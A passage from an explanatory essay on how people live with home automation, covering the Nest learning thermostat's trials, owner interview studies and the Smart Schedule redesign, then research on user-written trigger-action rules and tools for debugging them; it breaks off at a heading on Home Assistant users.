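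More than a third of the placebo group preferred a new version they had never received. Had Nest surveyed only the people with the redesign, it could have reported that they favored the new software by almost three to one. Judging by the placebo group, most of that preference would probably have appeared without any change. The 10-percentage-point difference between the groups is a fairer estimate of the redesign's effect. Of the people Nest surveyed, 83% answered.

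Nest took the drop in adjustments as evidence that the schedule fitted people better. That may be right, but like the software, this interpretation assumes that people who leave the thermostat alone are content. People who had given up on correcting it would also have made fewer adjustments. The survey is the only check that doesn't depend on this assumption. It supports Nest's interpretation, though slightly more people disliked the redesign than disliked the placebo.

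For a separate simulation of energy savings, Nest used records from customers who had turned Auto-Schedule off soon after installing the thermostat. It wanted adjustments that reflected people's preferences rather than their responses to a schedule the thermostat had already learned. Mozer had faced the same problem in his house as his hours became more regular. This gave Nest cleaner data, but customers who turned the feature off may have differed from those who kept it.

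### A guest or a new routine?

A simple example, which is not Nest's algorithm, shows why tuning could not fully solve this problem. Suppose a thermostat adopts a setting after people make the same adjustment *k* days in a row. A household normally keeps its living room at 68°F in the evening, but when a guest comes to stay, somebody turns the heat up to 74°F each evening for her.

| *k* | Three-day visit | Four-day visit | Lasting change of habit |
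|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Becomes routine | Becomes routine | Two days of manual correction |
| 3 | Becomes routine | Becomes routine | Three days of manual correction |
| 4 | Ignored | Becomes routine | Four days of manual correction |
| 5 | Ignored | Ignored | Five days of manual correction |

If the thermostat learns a setting after *k* = 3 days of the same adjustment, and someone turns it up to 74°F on each day of a guest's three-day visit, it will heat the room to 74°F on the fourth day, after the guest has left. The owner then has to turn it down for three evenings to remove the setting, because the thermostat applies the same test to those adjustments. Raising *k* to 4 prevents this error, but a four-day visit would still cause it, and the thermostat would take four days to adapt if the owner started a job with different hours.

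No value of *k* can distinguish a four-day visit from the first four days of a new routine. On the fourth evening the thermostat has the same record in both cases, 74°F four times in a row, so it must respond the same way in both and will be wrong in one. This applies to any rule that uses only the adjustments.

Past experience can make the guess more accurate. If three out of four such runs in this household had turned out to be visits, the best guess would be another visit, and it would be wrong one time in four. The patent by Matsuoka and colleagues uses history this way. A day that looks very different from the previous fifteen need not change the schedule until more days like it accumulate. This works well if, say, guests come only at weekends, but poorly the first time anything happens. To do better, the thermostat needs information from outside the record of adjustments, such as a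 calendar or an answer from the owner.

Real products have used small values of *k*. Another Nest patent, *Energy efficiency promoting schedule learning algorithms for intelligent thermostat*, cites an earlier self-programming thermostat that looked for patterns such as three similar overrides on consecutive days. The Nest adopted a setting after one day during its first week and after two days from then on. A guest who arrived on a Monday could therefore change the household's weekday schedule by Wednesday. The same patent includes an option for the thermostat to tell the user about the schedule it has generated and let them decide whether to adopt it, instead of guessing.

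### The device on sale in 2026

The current model, the fourth generation, released in 2024, gives owners that choice. It was still Google's latest Learning Thermostat in late October 2026, when *Google's latest Nest Learning Thermostat just hit its lowest price ever* (Sutrich, 2026) reported a discount on it. In November, *Google Home app will show estimated Nest Thermostat energy savings next month* (Schenck, 2026) described planned updates to its sensors, display and savings estimates.

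Google has replaced Auto-Schedule with Smart Schedule, which "learns in a different way than earlier models", according to Google Nest's *An introduction to learning*. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the thermostat still learns mainly from temperature adjustments, but it also uses its motion sensor and the location of the owner's phone to change when the Sleep temperature starts and to add energy-saving Eco periods. Google does not say how many repeated adjustments it takes to change the schedule.

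Owners can choose among three settings. On Automatic, the thermostat changes the schedule and then sends a notification. On Suggestions, it proposes each change in the phone app, and the owner accepts or rejects it. When set to Off, it doesn't change the schedule. When people adjust the temperature, they also see a message that the thermostat is learning from the adjustment, so someone turning up the heat for a guest at least knows that it may count toward a routine.

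Google seems to have relaxed the old rule against setting temperatures the customer never chose. According to Google's *4th gen learning thermostat manual*, Smart Schedule might find that a "tiny adjustment" to the Sleep temperature would save energy without affecting comfort. The owner can refuse that adjustment beforehand if Smart Schedule is set to Suggestions, but if it is set to Automatic, they have to notice the change and reverse it.

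When an owner turns learning off, Google explains, the thermostat keeps its existing schedule and stops learning from later adjustments. If a guest's 74°F has become part of the schedule, it stays there until somebody edits it out. Owners can also permanently erase the learned preferences, but the thermostat then starts learning again unless they turn learning off too. Automatic changes based on whether anyone is home have a separate switch. An owner who wants to start over has to clear the weekly schedule as well. Kenney (2026) explains in *The Google Nest Learning Feature Isn't For Everyone* that the thermostat then holds the last programmed temperature until the owner sets up a new schedule.

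## What people reported after living with the Nest

Nest counted dial turns in its trial, which gave little idea of what owners thought their thermostats were doing. Yang and Newman, at the University of Michigan, asked owners directly, interviewing 23 people between February and September 2012 in 19 American households that had bought the first version of the Nest. In ten of those households, the person mainly in charge of the thermostat also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. Once a week, the diarists uploaded screenshots of the schedule and of the Energy History, a log of when the heating or cooling had run, so the researchers could compare what people wrote with what the device had done.

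Eight of the ten households that kept diaries had owned the thermostat for less than three weeks when they started, so most of the diaries cover the period when it was building its first schedule.

Yang and Newman recruited participants through email and social media, and by contacting people who had posted about their Nests. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men, and 12 designed or wrote software, websites or other interactive products for a living. Most were fairly affluent. Because the sample was unusual and there was no control group, the study is weak evidence of how common each problem was among Nest owners. It is better evidence on whether people could understand the device, since many of these owners could not, despite being better prepared than most.

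### What owners liked

Most participants were satisfied with the Nest overall, mainly because of its display and its phone and web controls. One Texan had owned a $20 programmable thermostat for four years and never programmed it. Yang and colleagues, who later reanalyzed the interviews, quoted him describing the Nest's schedule as "almost a game". A software developer in Massachusetts turned up the heat from an iPad beside his bed. A web designer in Michigan saw in the Energy History that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day. After raising the setting by one degree, he saw it run for six or seven, though a change in the weather could explain part of the drop.

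In these cases the owner decided, and the Nest made the decision easier to carry out or check. People had more trouble with Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away, which acted without them. Nine participants said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and eight said the learning worked badly. The other six appear in neither group. Some participants lived together, so the split by household was eight to seven.

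Many of the nine kept regular hours or rarely changed the temperature, which made their schedules easy to learn. They were also willing to correct the schedule by hand when it was wrong. Their verdict therefore reflects their regular routines and how easily they could fix mistakes, as well as the quality of the software.

### Settings with a reason behind them

A software designer in California told the researchers in February 2012 that his Nest worked well and seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, and she disliked hot weather, so the family turned the temperature down. The thermostat then treated the lower setting as the household's everyday preference. He could not find a way to correct such assumptions, and said, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

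If the researchers had spoken to him only in February, they would have counted him as satisfied. His complaint was about more than one visit. He said the Nest could follow only the clock, and his family did not live by it. Yang and Newman found that people who actively adjusted the temperature to suit changing circumstances tended to have more trouble with the Nest's learning. These people gave the software more adjustments to learn from, but more of those adjustments were made for reasons that would not apply the following week.

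An interaction designer in Michigan had the opposite complaint and called the Nest "arrogant". This owner set it to 75°F in the evening and wanted it to stay there all night, but the thermostat changed the setting. An ordinary programmable thermostat has a hold button that keeps the temperature where the owner sets it.

The Californian thought the Nest gave too much weight to what he did, while the Michigan designer thought it gave too little. But both wanted to control how long a setting lasted. The daughter's temperature should have lasted until she left, and the evening setting until morning. Turning the dial set the temperature but not how long to keep it.

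### Guessing how it worked

Few participants could explain how the thermostat made its decisions. A software developer in Arizona wondered how many adjustments it needed, whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse it, and what happened when several people in a house adjusted it. A designer in Michigan could not tell whether the thermostat had finished learning. He also did not know whether it ended Auto-Away only after detecting someone or could predict when people would return. He wrote in his diary that following the instructions required trust, "perhaps before trust is earned", and concluded that entering the schedule himself would be easier.

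People's most elaborate guesses were about Auto-Away. A software developer who lived alone in Arizona was working at home one afternoon when he noticed the house getting warmer. The thermostat had switched to Auto-Away, and the temperature had reached about 80°F. He set it back to 73°F and turned Auto-Away off. He wasn't certain that this had worked, so he still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him.

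A week later he found that the air conditioner had run all day while he was out, which cost him money. He regretted turning Auto-Away off, but he left it off because he expected it to go wrong and make him uncomfortable again.

An optometrist in Texas had the reverse problem. In the first weeks, Auto-Away came on while he and his wife were at home, and they pressed the thermostat to show they were there. Later, Auto-Away did not come on often enough. He suspected that they had corrected the thermostat too many times and trained it to treat the house as occupied. Months afterward, he decided instead that it was badly placed for detecting movement. Both explanations fit what he saw, but the first meant he should stop correcting the thermostat, and the second meant he should move it.

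In four of the ten diary households, the system wasted energy at least once because Auto-Away did not come on when everyone was out. The Michigan owner who called the Nest arrogant discovered during the hottest week that the feature had been failing for several days. That owner then scheduled a higher temperature for the daytime, when the house was empty, instead of relying on the sensor.

### Working around the learning

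The participants were surprisingly reluctant to give up the automatic features. Even those who thought the learning worked badly usually left it on, as long as it did not drastically change settings they had entered themselves. They found ways to limit the effects of its mistakes.

Some owners tidied the schedule their Nest had learned. Yang and Newman show one schedule, from a Massachusetts home, that changed the temperature many times on certain days. The homeowner had expected something closer to a sensible average. Another owner deleted the small changes so that his system would stop making them. The Michigan designer who wrote about trust reviewed and rewrote his learned schedule six days after installing the thermostat.

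Others regularly checked the schedule for entries that looked wrong. A sales manager in Texas found that the Nest had copied a 75°F setting he made one Wednesday at 4:30 to Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday. He could tell because the schedule labeled which setting he had made and which ones the Nest had learned. The two men puzzling over Auto-Away had no such way to trace an action to its cause. The sales manager was one of the nine who thought the learning worked well enough.

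A professor in Colorado entered his schedule by hand to keep his family's adjustments out of it.

A software designer in Minnesota tried to control what the Nest learned. He had adjusted it constantly during the first week because it was fun, and the resulting schedule was "all over the map". He erased the schedule, started again, and then changed the temperature no more than three times a day. But when the researchers talked to him after nine months, the thermostat had stopped learning. The learning had worked until he deleted some temporary changes it had stored. He did not know why it stopped, thought it was probably his fault, and was entering every setting himself.

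He had put more thought than most into teaching the thermostat, and he ended up with the chore it was supposed to remove. The workarounds also affected the data the software learned from. An owner who limits himself to three adjustments a day will sometimes put up with a temperature he dislikes to avoid teaching the thermostat the wrong thing. Nest's 2014 redesign treated an untouched dial as a sign of satisfaction, so it would have counted that temperature as one he liked.

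### A year later, few people were checking

In August and September 2013, Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 people from nine of the original households, two of whom had not taken part in the first study. They had lived with the Nest for 12 to 21 months. Only two said they still paid attention to it in order to save energy. Many had not looked at the schedule or the Energy History for six months or more, and most used the thermostat only to change the temperature directly.

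Several people described this as a success. The Arizona developer who had once walked past his thermostat every hour now said he did not have to "babysit" it. The Texan who had treated scheduling as a game said the Nest had faded into the background. His excitement had worn off within two months of buying it.

For the follow-up, the researchers asked people to look at their current schedules and energy records. Five participants, from four of the nine households, found that the thermostat was not doing what they thought. Yang and colleagues describe three of those households.

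The Arizona developer normally let his house warm to 85°F while he was out on weekdays. When he went away for a weekend, he switched the Nest to Away, assuming this would save energy. But the Away temperature was set to 80°F, apparently unchanged since he installed the thermostat a year earlier, so the air conditioner kept the empty house five degrees cooler than on an ordinary workday.

The optometrist and his wife also left for a weekend. After they had gone, he saw on his phone that the thermostat was in Away mode, so he expected it to stay that way until they returned. The Energy History showed that the air conditioning had come on while nobody was home, but Yang and colleagues do not establish why.

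The third household was a California couple with two Nests. The wife said the system detected when they were home and adjusted itself to the temperatures they liked at different times of day. When her husband checked, he found that one thermostat had no schedule, although its learning feature was on, and neither of them had noticed.

These failures were harder to notice than most of those in the first study. A man at his desk grew hot when Auto-Away came on, and he went to see what was wrong. But when the air conditioner cooled an empty house, nobody was there to feel it, and the only sign was a record that the owners had stopped opening. All the participants had believed their thermostats were working as expected, and without the interviews they might never have learned otherwise.

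Two of the three households had said the Nest remembered their settings well enough. Their satisfaction was sincere, but it did not show that the thermostat was working. Counting adjustments, as Nest's trial did, would not have revealed the problem either.

One participant, an aerial photographer in Michigan, had not checked his schedule for about a year. "I just have faith in it," he said. Asked why, he said that the thermostat was computerized and fancy and lit up when he put his hand near it. Those features show that the screen and motion sensor work, but not whether the schedule suits the household.

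People did not always fix the problems they knew about. One man could name two changes that would save energy, an earlier afternoon setback and a slightly higher temperature, but he had not made either. The optometrist's wife said she might start checking the thermostat before leaving for the day, then quickly admitted she would not.

Their inattention may have been reasonable. Running an air conditioner over a weekend wastes some money but does the household no other obvious harm, and people buy automatic devices so that they can think about something else. Inattention becomes a mistake when what owners overlook matters more to them than the effort of checking. Several of these owners had said they wanted to save energy, so the waste mattered to them at least somewhat.

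Only the third case directly involved a learned schedule. An old setting caused the first failure, and the cause of the second is unknown. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence that learned schedules get worse over time, though it is good evidence that people stop noticing what an automatic system does.

The sample may have affected the results too. Ten of the original 19 households did not return, and the follow-up quotes none of the eight people who had said the learning worked badly. People who distrusted the Nest might have watched it more closely.

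### Whether later evidence agrees

Nest's own figures suggest more active use. MIT Technology Review's *EmTech* (2014) reports that Yoky Matsuoka, then Nest's vice president of technology, told a conference that users touched the thermostat an average of 1.6 times a day. This is compatible with the follow-up, in which people still turned the dial but no longer looked at the schedule. Nest's average also includes new owners, who were the most curious.

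*Going smart, staying confused* (2019) found a similar mixture of satisfaction and extra work in London. Researchers interviewed a small group of residents before and after they replaced traditional thermostats with smart ones. Afterward, more of them were satisfied with how easy the controls were to use, and more had schedules that matched the hours they were home. But they also made one-off changes to the temperature and schedule more often. Unlike most households in the Michigan study, they had underfloor heating supplied by a district network, and the trial was too short to show whether their interest faded.

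Larger studies confirm that owners' behavior matters. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, which covers a pilot of the Nest in Washington State between 2013 and 2015, found that some people raised their settings after installation and others lowered them. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) used field experiments and almost four million records of thermostat activity, and found that users' behavior reduced the savings. Neither result shows what owners believed their thermostats were doing, so the finding about misplaced trust is still based mainly on nine households.

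The early adopters' tastes may not have been typical either. *A Luke-Warm Reception* reports an October 2016 survey of 1,007 British homeowners without smart thermostats. More than half found a self-learning schedule appealing, but at least a quarter disliked the idea of remote control, one of the features the Michigan participants liked best. The survey covers a much wider range of people, but they were judging short descriptions of features they had not lived with, and the Nest owners had also liked the idea of self-learning before they tried it.

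### Was the Nest just badly designed?

One objection to these studies is that they examined a first-generation product with obvious flaws that better engineering would fix. Yang and Newman concede much of this. The version they studied learned a schedule without considering who was home, whether there were guests, or the humidity and temperature outside, all of which a designer could have included. It also gave owners no convenient way to indicate which settings to remember, and it did little to explain its actions.

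They nevertheless argue that more sensors and better models would not remove the underlying problem. They draw on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto research center. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) studied people using a photocopier with a computerized help system. She transcribed what they said and did, and separated the actions the machine could detect from everything else. The machine could detect a closed cover or a page in the feeder, but not the users' conversation about what they were trying to do.

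In one session, two people wanted four copies of a several-page document. They put only the first page in the feeder, because older copiers took one page at a time. The machine made four copies of that page and displayed a message that the copies were ready. One of them asked aloud whether it had made four of the first page, which would have alerted anyone who knew the copier to the problem. The machine could not hear the question, and its message seemed to confirm that they were doing the job correctly. They loaded the second page while the machine was still waiting for them to remove the original, and neither they nor the machine could continue.

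Suchman called this a garden path, an error that goes unnoticed because the machine's response fits the user's mistaken idea of what is happening. She contrasted it with a false alarm, in which users see a fault where there is none. Another pair wanted five copies of a bound document and thought something had gone wrong when they got one, but the machine first needed a single unbound set of pages from which to make the rest.

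Yang and Newman take two gaps from this work. A machine has limited access to what its users are doing and why, and users have difficulty recognizing the machine's limits. The case of the Californian's daughter is an example of the first gap, because everybody in the house knew why the temperature was lower, but the system controlling it had no access to the reason. The optometrist's weekend is an example of the second, and another garden path. His phone showed Away, which fitted his belief that the house would stay in that mode, so he had no reason to look again.

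Yang and Newman argue that the first gap will never close completely, because some behavior is unpredictable, preferences change, and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They still see some use for learning, since other parts of life are regular enough to automate, but the software has difficulty telling the regular parts from the rest.

Going through the cases one by one suggests that the skeptic is partly right:

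| What happened | What a better design could do | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule absorbed a visitor's temperature | Let the owner mark the change as temporary | The owner has to remember to mark it |
| Auto-Away came on while someone was working | Add sensors in other rooms or use the person's phone | A sensor can miss someone, and a phone can be somewhere else |
| Learning stopped after the owner deleted entries | Show that learning has stopped and explain why | Very little |
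| Cooling ran in an empty house | Send an alert when the system starts cooling | The owner has to read the alert and act on it |

Better design could have largely solved the Minnesota owner's problem, and better sensing would have reduced the trouble with Auto-Away. The example of the visiting daughter supports Yang and Newman's argument more strongly. A sensor might have detected an extra person, but someone would have had to tell the thermostat that she was pregnant, that she disliked the heat, and that the family would want its old setting back when she left.

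Nest's 2014 redesign is a rough test of whether more data helps. It used data from more than the dial, yet people still made nearly as many adjustments as before. Some of those were surely changes of mind that no schedule could anticipate, but the result suggests that the additional data brought only a modest improvement.

Complaints about understanding the device also continued after the redesign. *Local UI expert now hates her Nest thermostat* (adamg, 2015), published three months after the redesign's release, quoted the usability specialist Kara Pernice on her own Nest. When she turned the heat up to 66°F, the display showed that the house would reach 66°F in an hour and twenty minutes and stay there until 10 p.m. The next day the temperature fell to 50°F for no reason she could discover. This is one person's account, and the cause might have been a faulty furnace or a setting somebody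 else had changed, but she could not tell which from the thermostat.

The original Nest learned both a temperature schedule and how long the house took to reach a temperature. Google says its later, simpler model, the Google Nest Thermostat, does not use Auto-Schedule. Owners set the schedule themselves, but the thermostat still learns this heating time. That is much easier to learn than a schedule, because the thermostat can measure how fast a house warms up without any information about why people want it warm, and it can check each prediction against its own thermometer.

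### Three proposals

Yang and Newman drew on their interviews to propose three ways to design around the gaps, but they had not tested any of them.

**Exception flagging** would let people tell the system not to learn from a particular action. The thermostat would keep learning from ordinary adjustments without asking about them, so people would only have to flag the unusual ones. The Californian could have turned the temperature down for his daughter and marked the change as temporary. Yang and Newman preferred this to a special training period or regular requests for feedback, because few people care enough about a thermostat to put up with either.

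They thought a button for this would be easy to build but hard to design well, because people do not always know at the time that an action is exceptional. Someone who turns up the heat on a cold night may not know whether the cold will last a day or a month. Exceptions are easier to recognize afterward, but then the system has to choose when to ask about them. The Nest's owners were already flagging exceptions after the fact when they deleted stray entries from their schedules. This can fail, as it did for the Minnesota owner, who believed that his deletions had stopped the learning altogether.

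**Incidental intelligibility** means explaining a system in small pieces while people are using it for something else. Nest owners usually wondered how the thermostat worked only when something had gone wrong, whereas most researchers studying explanations had assumed that users wanted to understand a system and would spend time on it. A brief message when someone turns the dial can reach people who would never open a help page. The fourth-generation Nest does something close to this when it notifies users that it is learning from an adjustment.

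The interviews support the proposal in one respect. Even a partial understanding led people to change their behavior, as when the Minnesota owner limited his adjustments. But that also makes a wrong explanation harmful. The optometrist thought he might have trained Auto-Away not to come on by correcting it too often. Someone who believed that could stop correcting its mistakes.

**Constrained engagement** means designing a learning system to need some attention from its users, but only a little. People have information that the thermostat lacks, such as that five guests are coming to dinner in an hour, so they need to give it thoughtful input occasionally and check its results. But a home might eventually contain dozens or even hundreds of such systems, and nobody could supervise them all closely.

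In 2013, Yang and Newman thought the Nest had mostly got this right, because its attractive display and Energy History encouraged people to take part. The follow-up a year later weakened that judgment. Owners had enjoyed checking the thermostat while it was new, but most then stopped. Yang and colleagues suggested that a schedule could expire after a time, or that the thermostat could periodically prompt people to choose between their existing schedule and a more efficient one. Either method would have led the California couple to discover much sooner that one of their thermostats had no schedule, but it would also bring back a little of the work that people had bought a learning thermostat to avoid.

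## Automation by rules that users write themselves

Some Nest owners dealt with the thermostat's learning by entering schedules themselves. Many people with other kinds of home automation always work this way, because their systems follow only instructions that someone has entered. If learning was the main cause of the Nest owners' trouble, people who write their own instructions should have more control over their homes and find them easier to predict.

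### Living with hand-built automation

In 2011, the year the Nest went on sale, Brush, Lee and colleagues reported in *Home Automation in the Wild* on visits to 14 households that already had home automation. They wanted to know why so few homes used such systems, which had been available for over three decades. From the households' good and bad experiences, they identified four barriers: the systems were expensive to own, inflexible, hard to manage and difficult to secure.

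The researchers suggested that installation should not require structural changes to a house, that owners should be able to combine devices, and that security settings should be simple enough for people to manage with confidence. All of these problems can arise without a machine guessing what people want. Fourteen households are too few to show how common each problem was, but their long experience makes their accounts more informative than those of people who had just bought a system.

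The systems are still hard to manage. He, Martinez and colleagues (*When Smart Devices Are Stupid*) surveyed 72 people about recent bad experiences with smart devices at home, and participants described struggling to diagnose what had gone wrong.

Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), in *Control in Context*, surveyed 43 smart-home owners, interviewed eight of them, and found that people went back to controlling devices directly after breakdowns. For example, a "good night" routine might turn off the porch lights and lock the front door through a single app. If the door stays unlocked, the fault could be in the lock or the app, and locking the door by hand may be quicker than finding out which. But people can only do this if they notice the failure, and someone who is already asleep won't notice until morning.

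### How a rule works

Most research on rules that people write for their homes concerns trigger-action rules, which take the form "if this happens, do that." Ur and colleagues found in 2014 that such rules could express most of the behaviors their participants wanted from a smart home. The simplest rules have one trigger and one action, such as turning on a light when somebody comes in.

Many systems also let the user add a condition. *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (Anik, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Home Assistant, a free program that people run on a computer at home to control devices from different makers. The rule turns on the office lights when a motion sensor detects movement, provided the sun is less than four degrees above the horizon. Movement is the trigger, which starts the rule. The sun's height is the condition, which the software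 checks only after the trigger occurs.

This order can make a rule fail in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose someone sits down in the office before sunset and keeps still while reading. The sensor detected them when they came in, but it was still light, so the rule did nothing. Sunset is not a trigger, so the room gets darker until the sensor next detects movement. The rule needs a second trigger for when the sun drops below four degrees. In *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, Nandi and Ernst built a tool for errors caused by missing triggers. It analyzes a rule's actions to work out which triggers the rule needs. They tested it on 96 rules that people had written for openHAB, another open-source platform.

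### Events and states

The office rule combines an event, which happens at a moment (someone arrives, rain starts), with a state, which lasts for a while (someone is home, it is raining). Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, studied how people deal with this difference. Their work concerned services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that"), which already had millions of users. In two user studies, people interpreted rules inconsistently and made errors when creating rules to produce a given behavior.

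The difference is easy to miss because everyday English uses "if" for both. Suppose the rule is "if it is raining and I arrive home, turn on the light". It starts raining at 5 p.m., the owner gets home at 6, the rain stops at 7, and another shower starts at 9.

| How the software interprets the rule | When the light turns on |
|---|---|
| Rain starts at the same moment as I arrive (two events) | Never |
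| I arrive while it is raining (an event and a state) | 6 p.m. |
| Rain starts while I am home (an event and a state) | 9 p.m. |
| It is raining and I am home (two states) | 6 p.m. and 9 p.m. |

The owner almost certainly means the second version. If the software treats both parts as events, the rule will almost never run, and the owner may blame the lamp or the phone that reports their location. If it treats both as states, the rule works at 6 p.m. but also turns on a light at 9, perhaps in a room where a child is asleep. An owner who tested the rule only by coming home in the rain would miss this.

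Actions also differ in how long they last. Huang and Cakmak separate instantaneous actions, such as sending a message, from extended ones, such as brewing a pot of coffee, which take time and then finish. Turning on a light is a sustained action, because the light stays on until something turns it off. Someone who thinks of the rule as "keep the light on while it's raining and I'm home" will expect the light to go off at 7 p.m. The rule doesn't turn it off, so the owner needs another rule or has to use the switch.

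Clearer wording may help less than one would hope. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, participants tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. But "when" may be no better than "if" at helping people tell events from states. This is plausible, since people say both "when I get home" (an event) and "when I'm home" (a state).

People also misjudge rules that somebody else has written. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Brackenbury and colleagues identified ten types of bug, related to the flow of control, timing and mistaken expectations. They showed 153 people prewritten rules, half of which contained a bug, and tested whether they could predict what each rule would do. For most types of bug, participants found it harder to predict correctly what a rule would do when it contained the bug. This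 weakens the main argument for written rules, which is that the owner can read them. An owner may read a faulty rule, the kind they most need to understand, and still expect it to do the wrong thing.

### Rules that work alone and fail together

Homes usually have more than one rule. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, describe a man who has one rule that locks his door at 7 p.m. and another that unlocks it when he arrives. If he comes home at 8 p.m., the door unlocks and stays unlocked, because the first rule runs only at 7 p.m. Both rules worked as he wrote them, but he may have assumed that the first would lock the door behind him.

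One rule can also trigger another. In another of their examples, one rule unlocks the door as the owner gets near, and a second turns off the security camera whenever the door is unlocked. Together, they turn the camera off before the owner is inside. Neither rule mentions both the owner's location and the camera, so someone reading them one at a time may not notice the problem.

Researchers have built tools that search a home's rules for such patterns. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) describes one called EUDebug, which highlights possible problems and lets users simulate their rules step by step. In the paper's exploratory study, EUDebug helped 15 people identify and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms.

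A tool can find a pattern in a user's automation rules but cannot determine whether the user wants it. McCall and colleagues surveyed 447 smart-home users about patterns that earlier research had treated as suspect, and participants did not always consider them undesirable. In one such pattern, two triggers lead to the same action. An owner may well want the hall light to turn on both when the front door opens and when someone comes downstairs. Participants still generally agreed that a tool for finding the patterns would be helpful.

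Another approach is to let people describe the result they want and have software check the rules against it. The man with the door could specify that it should never be unlocked after 7 p.m. McCall and colleagues tested fill-in-the-blank templates for such statements. In some scenarios over 90% of participants wrote a suitable statement, while in others nobody did. AutoTap is a research system that turns such statements into rules. In its own user study, novices made significantly fewer mistakes with it than when they wrote trigger-action rules directly.

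Even a correct statement can be too strict. If a man specifies that his door must never be unlocked after 7 p.m., he would be locked out when he gets home at 8. He probably wants the door to lock again a minute after he closes it, but to write that he has to think of his own late arrival. Specifying an outcome saves him from working through the triggers, but he still has to imagine the situations it will apply to.

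### Finding the fault

The studies so far mostly tested whether people could write or understand a rule. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) followed participants from the moment something went wrong to their attempt to fix it. In a real home, days or weeks can pass before a rule fails, so the team used a 3-D simulator in which participants walked around a house with 162 smart devices and could speed up time.

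Thirty people in the United States spent a total of 84 hours on the study. After a tutorial, each worked on five sets of rules that were nearly right. One set opened a blind when it was dark outside, and another sometimes left the garage door open. A researcher told participants the goal and the problem but not the cause. They went through daily routines in a simulated house until they saw the rules go wrong, and then tried to fix them. Ten participants had only an editor like those in existing products, and the other twenty had one of two experimental aids.

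In four of the five tasks, at most two of the ten people without an aid fully fixed the rules. Half of them fixed the fifth, in which a light turned on too late in winter and the only change needed was from 6:20 p.m. to 4 p.m.

In 21 of the 50 sessions without an aid, participants misunderstood what the parts of a rule did, and none of those 21 ended with a complete repair. Many confused events with states. A rule that starts "if brightness goes below level 3" runs only at the moment the reading crosses that level, but several people thought it applied for as long as the room was dark. Others added "while the clock is 10 p.m." to a rule, expecting it to run at 10 as well as at its usual times. Instead, the rule then ran only if its trigger occurred at 10 p.m., so it almost never ran.

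People also imagined connections between rules. In the blind task, some participants added a rule to close the blind at 10 p.m. and believed this would keep it closed, but the original rule could still open it at 11. To fix the fault, they had to add a condition to the original rule to stop it from running when it was dark outside. Four of the ten people in the unaided group did not realize the house had an outdoor light sensor that could check this.

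Participants with some programming experience did slightly better overall, but the difference could have been chance. Their experience also misled some of them. Seven people, six of whom had programmed before, gave up on the garage door because they were determined to write a loop that kept checking a sensor, which trigger-action rules do not allow. They needed only a single rule that closed the door when the infrared sensor stopped detecting something.

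These results probably exaggerate some difficulties that owners face at home, because the participants had not written the rules or chosen the devices and had little time to get to know either. In other ways, the study made the work easier. A researcher told participants that a fault existed and what it looked like, whereas an owner might not learn for weeks that the garage door sometimes stays open.

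### Help with repairs

With the first aid, participants looked at a timeline of what the devices had done and marked when an action should or should not have happened. The second aid was less work. Participants named the device and the action that was going wrong, and the software searched the record for times when someone had corrected it by hand. If a person closed a blind shortly after it opened automatically, the software counted the opening as a mistake.

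Both aids then looked for a repair in the same way. The software considered adding a condition to a rule, removing a condition, deleting a rule, or adding a new one. It replayed the recorded events to calculate what each change would have done, and kept a change only if it met this requirement:

mistakes corrected ≥ required share × number of mistakes

Suppose a light failed to come on when it should have on five evenings, and a repair must fix at least 80% of these failures. It would have to turn the light on at about the right time on at least four of the evenings. Zhang and colleagues accepted any time from ten minutes before the right moment to five minutes after it. The participant then chose from a list of repairs that met the 80% requirement.

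| Fault | Repair needed | Aids that did significantly better than the plain editor |
|---|---|---|
| Light turns on in a bright room | Add a condition | Both |
| Blind opens when it is dark outside | Add a condition | Neither |
| Light turns on too late in winter | Change the time | Neither |
| Garage door sometimes stays open | Add a rule | Timeline only |
| Entrance gate sometimes stays open at night | Add a rule | Timeline only |

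With only ten people in each group, a real improvement could easily have gone undetected. In the blind task, 50% to 60% of participants with an aid found the right repair, compared with 10% of those without one.

A system that learns from people's corrections will miss mistakes that happen when nobody is there or awake to notice. Participants were away or asleep when the garage door and gate faults occurred, so they did nothing that the software could interpret as a complaint. The researchers had encouraged participants to reverse by hand any wrong actions they did see, which people at home may not bother to do.

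The timeline worked in those cases because participants could go back and mark a fault after it happened. Each task took about eleven minutes with the timeline, compared with six with the other aid and five with the plain editor. But participants with the timeline showed less confusion about what had gone wrong and when, probably because they had to look through the history to find the fault.

With either aid, people could repair a rule without fully understanding it. Participants misunderstood how a rule worked in 23 sessions with the timeline and 20 with the other aid, but they still chose a correct repair in 14 and 12 of those sessions, respectively. Without an aid, nobody with the same kind of confusion succeeded. The participants who succeeded with an aid had not learned how the rules worked, so they might be just as confused when the next rule failed.

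Some people were too confused to recognize a good repair. In 10 of the 100 sessions with an aid, participants rejected every correct suggestion. One woman rejected a condition that would have kept the blind closed, because she thought it would make the blind open more often. Participants could view a reconstruction of what each repair would have done in the past, which might have corrected her mistake, but they did so in only 9 of the 100 sessions.

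People also read suggested rules less accurately. They misread words, such as "open" for "close", in 28 sessions with the timeline and 18 with the other aid, but in only one without an aid. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to misread a rule they did not write. If so, this is a problem for any software that drafts rules for people to approve, as language models now do. Approving a rule takes less work than writing one, but people also have less reason to read every word.

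### What Home Assistant users ask about

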